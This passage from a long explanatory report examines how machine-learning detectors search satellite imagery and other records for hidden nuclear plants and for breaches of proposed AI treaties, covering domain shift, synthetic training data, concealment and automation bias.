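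The analysts conclude that they could have set up automatic alerts and ordered a high-resolution image several years earlier. That seems plausible, but they already knew that this site had changed, and they picked the useful class by comparing it with a high-resolution photograph. The article does not count how many other sites on a watch list would have triggered the same alert because of a new farm. It also warmly recommends the software product it used.

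Radar could help with the shadows because it does not depend on sunlight, and it also works through cloud. Korda describes how analysts compare radar images from repeated passes over the same place and find changes too slight to show in a photograph, such as a road that heavy vehicles have disturbed. The technique is not new, but he says sharper commercial images and AI-enabled software now let analysts see changes in extreme detail. He thinks it could, in theory, help verify future arms control agreements.

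The recent find most similar to the Veland story is at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the start of construction to mid-December 2024. *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), from 38 North, a specialist outlet on North Korea, follows the work through a series of pictures. By 30 March the frame was up but the building was still open, and by 11 June it had a roof. The floor plan, with a large central hall and support offices, was one reason to suspect an enrichment plant.

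A change detector would have flagged the site within weeks, but analysts were already watching Yongbyon. It was more valuable to have an image from the short period before the roof went on and someone who knew what the inside of an enrichment plant looks like. Even with that evidence, analysts were still cautious a year later. CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) reports that the finished building has generators and cooling units and is "widely believed" to be an enrichment plant, a view it attributes to the IAEA.

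### Publishing a mistake

Open-source analysts publish their conclusions, so a mistaken one reaches the newspapers and the accused government at the same time. If an independent group, rather than Veland, had called the freeze-drying plant a secret enrichment site, Torvia would have had to answer in public, and most readers would have remembered the accusation better than the correction.

In *Raising standards* (Jane's Intelligence Review, 2019), Puccioni and Ashdown explain why such errors can get through. In military and intelligence services, two people generally have to check an image analysis before it goes out. Outside those services there was no formal qualification and little peer review, partly because there were few trained reviewers and partly because rival organisations did not want to help one another. An analyst who published a mistake might face few consequences. Former government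 analysts who spotted it might be unable to say so because they had signed secrecy agreements. Editors who would question an anonymous source closely often did not know what to ask about a satellite photograph, and the public tends to take a photograph as fact.

Machine learning adds to the risk because it produces suspected sites with so little effort. Anyone who published the Missouri network's list without human review would have falsely accused China of having missile sites in more than 2,000 places. The researchers published coordinates only for sites they had good reason to think were real.

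Accurate publication can do harm too. In 2013, Western media used satellite images to report that a cooling line at North Korea's reactor was active, a sign that the reactor was running. North Korea then tried to hide the line. A research group that publishes exactly which features its detector relies on helps governments evade it in the same way. But if the group keeps those features secret, outsiders can't check its work, and it becomes about as hard to assess as NGA. I don't think there is a general answer, though a group could often publish its error rates and hold back the detector's details.

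Images can be deliberately falsified, so an analyst who runs a detector on images supplied by someone else also has to ask whether they are genuine. The investigative group Bellingcat found that Russia's defence ministry had altered satellite images to blame Ukraine for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014.

Puccioni and Ashdown wrote after a July 2019 workshop in Boulder, Colorado, where analysts, satellite companies and journalists discussed these problems. The participants considered a professional association that would review members' work, an accreditation system and a university curriculum. Subramaniam Vincent, the ethics specialist who moderated the meeting, thought it might be too early to write a code of ethics, but that one could emerge with experience.

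Seven years later, Korda writes that most non-governmental experts, including himself, are still self-taught. He worries that without formal training in ethics and quality control, incorrect analyses will add to existing disinformation. The Federation of American Scientists has begun running training camps. The first, in Washington in June 2025, included sessions on ethics, and the second, in Montreal in June 2026, drew more than 250 applications. The camps will probably make analysts more careful, but they do not provide a second person who must agree before an analysis is released.

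## Why do detection models miss sites unlike those they were trained on?

The Missouri group's network found nearly all the missile sites opposite Taiwan partly because they resembled the 94 Chinese sites in its training data. A detector of enrichment plants may have to work in a country that supplied no training examples. Domain shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on, often explains why a detector that did well in tests does badly in use.

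### How a detector learns the wrong lesson

Suppose Veland's engineers collect 100 satellite pictures of known enrichment plants, most of them on pale desert ground, and 100 pictures of ordinary factories, nearly all from green country close to home. Training software runs through the pictures many times, adjusting the network's internal numbers so that it labels more of them correctly. The training doesn't specify which features identify an enrichment plant, and the colour of the ground separates the two sets about as well as the shape of the buildings does, so the network may end up relying on the ground.

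The engineers have set aside some pictures of each kind for testing, and the detector gets 95 per cent of them right. That figure is accurate for pictures from the same collection, where the plants stand on pale ground. But Torvia is green and mountainous, so the detector could miss a Torvian plant even if its buildings look exactly like those in the training pictures. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* points out that developers usually train and test detectors on images from one source, and that performance drops substantially on images from elsewhere.

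One real model labelled dogs as wolves if there was snow behind them. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall of Sandia mention this case in *But it Looks so Real!* and found a stranger one in their own work on nuclear safeguards. They wanted a model to recognise remote manipulators, which are mechanical arms for handling things at a distance. They trained it on computer-generated arms set against randomly chosen panoramic photographs of industrial scenes, then tested it on real photographs. Next, they kept the same arms but replaced the panoramas with ordinary flat photographs, also industrial and randomly chosen.

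Accuracy fell, and it fell further with plain-coloured backgrounds. The snow had appeared with wolves in the training pictures, but these backgrounds were random and gave no clue to whether an arm was present. The researchers had expected them to make no difference.

### What changes between training and use

Region is the most obvious source of domain shift, since soil, roofing and street layout differ from country to country. *WILDS* (2020), a set of tests for domain shift, includes one on finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields taken from above. A model trained on European fields scored 49.6 per cent on fields in other parts of the world. Those fields might simply have been harder, so the researchers replaced some of the European pictures with pictures from the test fields, kept the total the same and trained the model again. The score on the same test photographs rose to 63.3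 per cent, so unfamiliarity had lowered it by nearly 14 points.

The same site looks different from season to season. Snow covers rooftop equipment, and trees hide a road in July that is visible in November. Low winter sun lengthens shadows, and the commercial change-detection program picked up only shadows at the Saudi missile factory.

A change of satellite can affect a model as much as a change of country. A square roof vent 60 centimetres wide fills four pixels if each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, but only a twenty-fifth of one pixel if each covers three metres. A model that relied on vents could not use them in the coarser images. But a new satellite does not always reduce accuracy. *WILDS* looked for a sudden drop after WorldView-3 came into use in 2014 and found none.

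The mix of sites can change even if each type of building looks the same. In the *WILDS* satellite images, Africa has far fewer recreational facilities than other regions and far more single homes. When an image is ambiguous, a model tends to predict the types that were common in its training data, which leads to errors where those types are rare. If only two of Veland's 100 plants are small ones inside older buildings, the detector will be biased against identifying that type everywhere.

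Finally, the target itself may look different from the training examples. China built its newer missile silos under inflatable domes, and a detector trained only on older, uncovered silos would have learned nothing that leads it to give a dome a high score. Several of these changes usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them caused a miss.

### How much accuracy falls

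The best-known measurement for buildings is another of the *WILDS* tests, FMoW-WILDS. The model has to sort colour satellite images from more than 200 countries into 62 categories, such as shopping mall or road bridge. The researchers trained a network on about 77,000 images from before 2013, then tested it on images of other locations, some from the same years and some from 2016 onwards.

| Region | Accuracy on images from 2002–2013 (%) | Accuracy on images from 2016–2018 (%) | Drop (points) |
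|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 59.7 | 53.0 | 6.7 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | 5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | 2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | 10.8 |

The average hides the drop in Africa, which matters most to anyone searching a particular country. Africa was one of the two regions where the network did best on the older images, so testing on those images would not have revealed the problem. A shortage of training images does not explain the drop by itself, because Oceania also had few and stayed at the top. The researchers suggest that buildings in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, whereas Africa is more distinct and may have changed more over the period. The changed mix of buildings probably also contributed.

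Replacing half of the training images with later ones raised the score for the worst region on the later test from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent. Three training methods designed to cope with domain shift did no better than ordinary training. None of these figures carries over directly to a search for enrichment plants, which requires yes-or-no judgments about a very rare kind of site.

Most public test sets also cover the world unevenly. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) built *MMEarth-Bench* because existing sets had poor global coverage. *OT on the Map* (2026) measures domain shift between countries or regions rather than whole continents, because continents vary so much internally. To have enough data, it keeps only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, and a closed state that worries inspectors may well not be among them.

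### Whether larger models close the gap

Most of these measurements are several years old, and developers have since built many geospatial foundation models like the one that Kim adapted to map North Korea. A model trained on images of most of the planet should encounter fewer places unlike those in its training data, but this is surprisingly hard to verify.

Part of the difficulty is that published scores disagree. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examines 152 papers and finds 47 cases in which scores differ by at least five points for what the papers describe as the same model and the same kind of test, including 18 in which they differ by at least ten. The average drop in FMoW-WILDS was 6.7 points, so a model could appear to have closed that gap only because its developers prepared the images differently.

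Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this noise in *geo-eval-harness* by running 100 models under identical conditions on 20 datasets. The margins of error overlapped in 73 per cent of comparisons between two of the ten best classification models on a single dataset. General-purpose image models were about as good as geospatial ones on ordinary colour pictures, but the geospatial ones did better on images that also record light outside the visible range.

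*EO-Jev* (2026) reports the most encouraging of the 2026 results, which came from further training a general model on labelled satellite images. On later pictures from the FMoW collection, away from any training site, the model's accuracy on a test by country rose from 44.4 to 70.3 per cent. It gained an average of 23.8 points on the kinds of test covered in training, but only 8.0 on tests kept out of training, where it did best on tasks similar to ones it had practised. The training therefore helped about three times as much with familiar material as with unfamiliar material, and the gap between the two grew.

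Models seem to transfer better to later years than to new places. *When local gains fail to transfer* (2026) uses the output of Earth-observation foundation models to predict where wildfires will burn. A predictor trained on one landscape still worked fairly well there in later years, but it lost most of its advantage in other regions. Training on a small number of local examples worked better than training on a much larger number from elsewhere. This is a problem for Veland, which lacks local examples of Torvian enrichment plants.

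*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) compares models across several kinds of shift. It pairs datasets that differ in region, sensor, period or source, a method described in *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026). The three best models each ranked first on only one or two kinds of shift, so an agency that picked the best model for new sensors could end up with a mediocre one for new regions.

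A model's scores can also become less reliable when imaging conditions change. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the images it scores at 0.9 are what it indicates. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) simulates such changes and finds that models with almost identical performance on clean images lose both accuracy and calibration, and that their ranking changes. If Veland chose a threshold of 0.7 because it missed a quarter of the plants in a test at home, the same threshold might miss half the plants in Torvia, and the analyst would see no sign of the change on the screen.

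### Examples from sites that nobody hid

All these tests use places whose owners did not care how they looked in satellite images. Compliance work is different because the model learns from labelled examples of known facilities but has to find unknown ones.

*Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure*, by Elliott, Shields and colleagues (2022) of Idaho National Laboratory, illustrates the difficulty. The researchers hoped eventually to help analysts find undeclared nuclear facilities. They started with 338 known power reactors, which gave 242 usable sites, and trained a network to tell reactors from hydroelectric dams, gas-fired power stations and electrical substations. It identified reactors correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its few mistakes mainly involved substations and dams. The researchers list "Looks can be deceiving" among the field's difficulties, and they call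 their result encouraging but say it needs rigorous testing.

The result is good, but commercial power reactors are an easy test. They are large, they feed the national grid, their addresses are public, and their operators have no reason to disguise them.

Adding the secret plants that intelligence services have discovered to the training set would help a little, but it would introduce a new bias. Only plants that have been found can be added, and the easiest to find are presumably the worst concealed, so the detector would learn what failed concealment looks like.

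Suppose the hall in the mountain valley really is used to freeze-dry fruit, and Torvia's enrichment plant is inside an old textile mill on the edge of a port. The change detector found nothing at the mill because no new building went up. Lorry traffic is unchanged, and the engineers kept the new cooling equipment to a size that a working mill might need. The detector scores the mill 0.08 and the fruit plant 0.72.

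Ordinary domain shift comes from unplanned differences in geography or weather. In Torvia, somebody worked out what enrichment plants usually look like and built one that looks different. A model's average performance on sites that nobody tried to disguise can't predict how often this would succeed, because that depends on the owner's skill and resources.

A disguised plant still needs electricity and deliveries, and it still has to release waste heat. Large data centres have similar needs. A detector that combined signs of power use, deliveries and heat would be harder to fool than one that relied on the shape of a roof, but its makers would again have to learn what those signs look like from facilities they know.

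### Training on invented pictures

If real examples are rare, engineers can use synthetic images, which are generated by computer. Because they know exactly what each image contains, they can label it correctly with no extra work. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the method as promising for international security but still mostly experimental there.

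Sandia ran the most thorough public trial in safeguards. It used computer-generated images, and Gastelum, Shead and Marshall explain in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* why real ones are hard to get. The IAEA keeps its own images confidential, and companies and states regard theirs as sensitive. Old pictures are lost when their file formats become obsolete. There are no pictures at all of some technologies that are physically possible but little used, and that a cheat might therefore choose.

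Researchers generated a million images of the steel cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The images imitate photographs taken from the ground, not from a satellite. They show rusty and new cylinders, alone or in rows, indoors and outdoors, and the researchers say people often mistake the images for real photographs.

Computer-vision models did not respond to synthetic images as people do. In a check on the larger type of cylinder, a model trained on synthetic images and tested on new ones found more than 85 per cent of the cylinders, and more than 87 per cent of its flags were right. On real photographs of the smaller type, models trained in the same way found only about half of the cylinders, and only about 28 per cent of their flags were right. The comparison is imperfect because the two types differ and the smaller one is harder to recognise,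 but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The researchers then looked at the false alarms. Uranium cylinders were the only round objects in the early models' training images, so the models also flagged barrels and gas bottles. Some models also labelled people as cylinders, because the synthetic scenes contained no people. The team added propane tanks, beer kegs and other decoys as examples of harmless objects. The share of flags that were correct doubled to about 58 per cent, but the share of real cylinders found fell from about 50 to about 35 per cent. An agency under pressure to clear its analysts' queue could easily make the same change and notice the drop in false alarms but not the extra misses.

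Sandia ran these trials to improve the images and did not tune the models for their best performance, so the figures are rough. Models that draw a box around each object, rather than judging the whole picture, missed considerably fewer. The researchers conclude that vision models learn the wrong features. They blame the models rather than the synthetic images because people recognise the cylinders in both the real and the synthetic ones. Fixing either the models or the images would satisfy most users. In *Reducing the Feature Distance between Real and Synthetic Data*, Shead (2024) tries to bring synthetic images closer to real photographs in the features that models use.

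For undeclared sites, engineers are also limited to the designs they think of. They can draw an enrichment plant that nobody has built, which no archive could supply. But Veland's team might draw plants in caves and under warehouses and never think to draw one in a textile mill.

### Warnings that an image is unfamiliar

Detectors will still encounter unfamiliar images, so another approach is to flag them. A second program compares each new image with the training data, often by comparing the activity they produce inside the detector's network, and raises a warning if they differ greatly. The analyst then knows to put less trust in a low score for that image.

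*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) tests warnings that an image is unlike the training data, using European satellite images of ten land types. To test a change of place, it trains on the western half of the area and tests on the eastern half. To test a new kind of land, it trains on nine types and tests on the tenth, repeating this for each type. An analyst with images of a dozen known enrichment plants could use the second design, leaving out one kind of plant at a time and checking whether the detector finds it or at least warns that it is unfamiliar. This would be a much harder and more realistic test than holding back random images.

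*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds a trade-off between how well tools detect distribution shift and how quickly they respond. That could matter for an agency that scans whole countries every day, but less for one that studies a few hundred sites.

A warning that an image is unlike the training data does not mean that the site is suspicious. In a country very different from those in the training data, nearly every image would trigger a warning, and analysts would be back to looking at everything. A site disguised as a textile mill might trigger no warning, because the innocent training examples may include hundreds of mills. Such warnings are useful for unfamiliar geography and undisguised new designs, but close to useless against a good imitation of something ordinary.

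### Concealment aimed at the model

A state that knows its rivals use detectors could also try to fool the software itself. Computer scientists have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a model misclassify it, even if a person would hardly notice them. They call such images adversarial. A state might do this by painting a pattern on a roof or resurfacing a car park. Sandia's experiment with the mechanical arms suggests that altering the surroundings might be enough, although it did not test deliberate deception.

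Sandia expected this problem. Its early plan for the cylinder images, *A Large Safeguards-informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset For Computer Vision Research And Development*, included adversarial images alongside real and synthetic ones so that researchers could study how models perform on them.

If a model decides which images people open, concealment from the model doesn't have to look natural to a human eye, as traditional camouflage does. An analyst who saw odd stripes on the roof of a textile mill would probably order a sharper picture, but she won't see the mill if the model gives it a score as low as 0.08.

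The trick would still be risky for Torvia. It doesn't have Veland's detector, so it would have to test the trick on a public model and hope that it also worked on Veland's. It would also learn little about whether the trick had worked, since silence from Veland could mean that analysts had missed the mill or that they were quietly watching it. If anyone opened the image for another reason, the stripes would look more suspicious than a plain roof. A careful cheat would probably prefer an ordinary disguise, which works on both software and people.

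### Why misses stay hidden

An agency can count a detector's false alarms because analysts review the flagged images and reject those that show, for example, a warehouse. It has no such record of misses, because the detector never flags them for review. To calculate the share of plants that the detector missed, the agency would have to know how many plants there are, which is what it was trying to find out. The Missouri researchers knew that their process had lost the sixteenth missile site only because other people had searched the whole area by eye.

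Checking a random sample of the images that the detector did not flag can reveal missed sites when they are common, but not when they are very rare. Suppose Torvia has 200,000 industrial buildings, and the detector flags 2,000 of them but misses the mill. If analysts examine another 2,000 at random from the remaining 198,000, they double their work and have only about a 1 per cent chance of including the mill. Even then they would have to recognise it. If they found nothing, they could conclude only that the detector was not missing hundreds of plants, which they had no reason to suspect.

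An agency can add pictures of known plants to the detector's queue and count how many it flags. This catches software faults and some effects of region or season, but it measures misses only for the kinds of plant the agency already has pictures of. To find misses of other kinds, the agency depends on sources independent of the detector, such as an informant or a shipping record that leads to a mill the detector missed. If the agency has kept the scores of images the detector never flagged, it can then look up how the detector scored the site and when. Few people would think to store millions of low scores for this, though they take up very little space.

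Retraining can make the blind spot permanent. When Veland updates its detector, it adds the plants its analysts have confirmed, all of which they found because the plants resembled earlier examples. It also needs new pictures of innocent buildings, and the easy way to get them is to sample at random from places the detector never flagged. Enrichment plants are so rare that the sample will almost never include one. But if it included the mill, the next detector would be trained on a picture of an enrichment plant labeled "factory".

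## What could these tools detect of a breach of an AI agreement?

A detector of enrichment plants can be trained on known plants, but there are no confirmed breaches of an AI agreement to train on, because governments have not yet made one that includes verification. Estimates of what the tools could detect therefore have to start from draft rules and from what AI development looks like when nobody is hiding it.

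### Where the agreements stand

The United States and China have come closest to such an agreement. In September 2026 their officials added a dialogue on AI to the two countries' regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The announcements set no limits, so there was nothing to verify.

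In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump then met President Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or of when the two countries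 would negotiate them. At the summit, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The military understanding would be very hard to monitor even if the two governments wrote it down. A satellite can photograph a missile launch, but the picture is the same whether an officer or a program ordered the launch. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second is involved in some sense, but no sensor outside the command post could measure how carefully he read them.

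### What a draft agreement would forbid

Researchers have written far more specific rules than governments have. The strictest detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop developing AI much smarter than people, and stop others from developing it, until somebody knows how to make it safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, though they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

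Their draft limits training, the stage at which a developer builds a model by running a huge number of calculations over data. It measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as a multiplication. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would immediately rule out runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which the researchers estimate used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

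The draft also forbids anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Finally, the draft restricts research that would make AI more capable or undermine the monitoring.

The cap on chips makes it slow to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 running at about half its peak speed performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the limit, while 5,000 would need a little over two days. A satellite that passed over once a week could miss the entire two-day run, so a monitor would have to find the chips beforehand.

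The draft therefore creates four main kinds of breach, and each would leave different traces.

| Breach | Possible traces | Sensors and records | Models that could search them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centre | Building work, cooling equipment, power lines, waste heat | Optical, radar and thermal satellites; electricity records | Change detectors, image classifiers, models that flag unusual power use |
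| Training run above the limit | Thousands of chips working in step and exchanging data | Power meters and network monitors inside the data centre | Classifiers trained on power and network records |
| Diverted chips | Orders, resales and deliveries that do not add up | Customs, shipping and company records; intercepted messages | Language models that read documents, software that links related companies |
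| Forbidden research | Papers, job moves, conversations, computer code | Publications, job advertisements, intercepted messages, informants | Translation software, models that rank text by relevance |

### A hidden data centre

Very large data centres are the easiest to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI catalogue of ways to check an agreement, calls 100,000 H100s at one site "a large and likely detectable quantity". At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, such a site would use roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. It would need a substation, a lot of cooling equipment and many months of construction. Independent researchers already use commercial satellite images to follow the construction of the largest AI data centres. But the owners usually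 announce those sites, so the researchers know where to look and what the buildings are for.

Without the announcement, an analyst could probably tell that a building was a data centre, but not that it was for AI. One that stores e-mail also needs long halls, a good power supply and cooling. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips are not physically very distinctive. Some of the newest need liquid cooling, which might look different, but they think it plausible that other powerful chips will still run on air cooling. They conclude that monitors should watch both chips and data centres but rely more on tracking the chips.

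Suppose Torvia signs an AI agreement and installs 5,000 chips in an old textile mill by the port. The chips would use about seven megawatts, which might not look unusual for a working mill. A thermal satellite could record the warm roof, but many other roofs in the district are warm too, and Torvia's engineers could release much of the heat into the harbour. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of this size.

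A state could also hide several such mills. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train one model. Twenty mills with 5,000 chips each would match the site with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart suppose for illustration that this costs 30 per cent more than a single site, and consider that well within the budget of a state determined to cheat. The mills would have to exchange data, which might show up as heavy traffic on the cables between them. But encryption would hide the content, and many innocent companies also send large amounts of encrypted data between buildings.

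Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking the data centres a state has declared. They list satellite images and open-source information among the "less robust" supplements to their six main layers of verification. National intelligence agencies are one of the six layers, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear and note that third parties would struggle to verify the agencies' findings.

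Their scheme applies to thousands of chips in use for several months and deliberately excludes smaller work. MIRI's draft sets a much lower cap, which seventeen H100s would break. Those chips would use about 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars. They would fit in a cupboard, where a model that analyzes satellite images could not find them.

### A training run above the limit

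Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what the chips are doing. Training tends to make thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, and they exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. A classifier could learn these patterns from power meters and monitors on the cables between chips.

Scher and Thiergart think that classifying a data centre's work from outside measurements such as power use would probably be difficult if the state were trying to deceive the inspectors. They are more hopeful if the inspectors can see the data centre's code for a while, because they could then match each power record to the work that produced it. The classifier would train on the same chips it later monitored, which would remove much of the domain shift that affects satellite detectors. They rate the feasibility of this version as high,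 with less than two years of development. But it requires the inspected state to let foreigners read its code, however briefly, and they describe such access as extremely costly.

Another method is compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The unexplained share has to be very small. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Even if inspectors accounted for more than 98 per cent of them, leaving 100,000 unexplained, those hours would be enough for about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 36 times the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Three such months would exceed the threshold for its outright ban.

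Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work on other computers and compare the results. This would give them much firmer evidence than a classifier's score, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, and nobody has built one. Scher and Thiergart prefer, where possible, to make the breach impractical. They suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer questions, because slow connections can carry text, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would then have to check the cables rather than interpret the power records.

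### Diverted chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make the best ones. Scher and Thiergart think this supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A monitor could count chips as they leave the factory and look for any that don't arrive where they should.

Most of the evidence would be paperwork. It might show that a company founded last month ordered 2,000 chips, or that a delivery went to a warehouse without enough electricity to run them. A language model could read invoices and customs forms in many languages, and other software could link companies that share a director or an address. Researchers at King's College London similarly started from trade data when they found a suspected Pakistani centrifuge plant. Chip makers' tracking software is another possible source, though the supplier may have an interest in the result.

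This is the only one of the four breaches with real examples of cheating. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and its prosecutors have charged people with smuggling them. Those rules are American law rather than an international agreement, but a false customs label looks much the same under either. The examples are biased, though, because they come only from smugglers who were careless or unlucky enough to get caught.

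A state can also use restricted chips without moving them. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in a data centre abroad creates no shipping record. The evidence is in the data centre's customer accounts, where the renter may appear under another company's name. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such access in November 2026, according to AsiaOne. Congress is considering proposals to track licensed chips and close rental loopholes, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

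Chips made inside the suspected state are a bigger problem. Bessent says China is trying to build its own chips and is probably many years behind. If it catches up, China will hold the records at the start of the supply chain. American monitors would then need access to Chinese factories, or would have to estimate production from the machines and materials the factories bought.

### Forbidden research

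Research into better training methods would leave almost nothing for these tools to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that these methods become about three times more efficient every year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Researchers need computers for the experiments behind such a gain, but the idea itself may fit in a few pages of notes. MIRI's draft therefore relies heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

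Machine learning could help search what researchers write and what agencies intercept. It could also look for AI specialists who suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and concluded that the Americans were secretly building a bomb. Today, though, many AI specialists stop publishing because they have joined a company that keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons, so most of the people the software flagged would be innocent.

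An intercepted message would also be hard to classify. Engineers discussing how to make a model cheaper to run may use the same words as engineers breaking the rules, and the difference could depend on a legal definition that negotiators have not yet written. Mistranslating one technical term could make permitted work look like a breach.

### No breaches to train or test on

To detect hidden data centres and training runs, engineers would have to train their models on legal examples, since developers can currently build data centres and carry out training runs in the open. They could use pictures of AI data centres and power records from large training runs. A model trained on these would learn what AI development looks like, but little about how it might be concealed.

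The agreement itself would make the examples less useful. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to train their largest models in a few big data centres as long as nobody forbids it. After a ban, they expect cheats to work covertly and perhaps to spread the training over many sites. The agreement would therefore cause a domain shift on the day it took effect, because all the earlier pictures would show the work of developers who had no reason to hide it.

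Testing the software would be even harder. If it found no breach in five years, Veland could not tell from that record whether Torvia was honest or the software was useless. Veland also could not estimate the base rate, the share of cases that really are breaches. Only a few states can build the most advanced AI, and there might be one breach, or none, in the whole life of an agreement.

Veland could create examples itself. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and red teaming, in which a friendly team tries to defeat the system. A Veland ministry could install 5,000 chips in an old factory at home without telling the analysts and see whether they found it. The chips would cost about $150 million at the 2025 price, though Veland could use them for ordinary work afterwards. The exercise would produce a real miss or detection, but it would measure performance only against the tricks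 that Veland's own engineers thought of.

### Data centres change quickly

Even good examples would soon be out of date. Suppose Veland trained a detector on data centres from the early 2020s, most of which used air cooling. The detector might learn to identify data centres by the large fans and air-handling units outside, and so give a low score to a newer building with different equipment for liquid cooling. Developers could change the layout again before Veland had collected enough pictures of the new one.

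The size of the target changes too. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, work that needs 100,000 chips now will need about 11,000 in two years, and better chips will reduce the number further. A detector that searched for buildings large enough to hold 100,000 chips could then miss smaller buildings where the same work was possible. The US government has also had to revise the definition of an AI chip in its export rules, and Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary gaming chips might one day be useful for training if somebody connected enough of them.

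Negotiators could make breaches easier to detect through the rules they choose. Suppose the agreement required states to declare every data centre that used more than five megawatts, whatever its purpose. Veland's analysts would no longer have to tell an AI data centre from a bank's, because any undeclared one above that limit would be a breach. The drawback would be that many ordinary businesses had to register and perhaps accept visits, and a cheat could still stay below five megawatts. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach. If Torvia's guards kept inspectors out of the textile mill, the inspectors would have a definite breach to report, even if the detector had given the building a low score.

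## Do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

An analyst has to decide what to do about a detector's flag, sometimes when her other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists began studying this kind of decision in the 1990s, with aircraft in mind. The aviation industry had automated much of a pilot's work to reduce human error, and the psychologists suspected that the new equipment was also causing errors.

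### Experiments in the cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and displayed which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid would sometimes be wrong, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

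The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, displayed nothing for six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions (errors of commission), although checking the gauges or the map would have exposed the mistake. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six. The unaided students received no automated instructions, so there is no comparison figure for errors of commission.

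The aided students still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 in the other group, so an agency that measured only average performance would be right to conclude that the aid was worth having. But a compliance judgment may depend on a single building, and the agency cannot learn much from an average about what happens when the software is wrong about that building.

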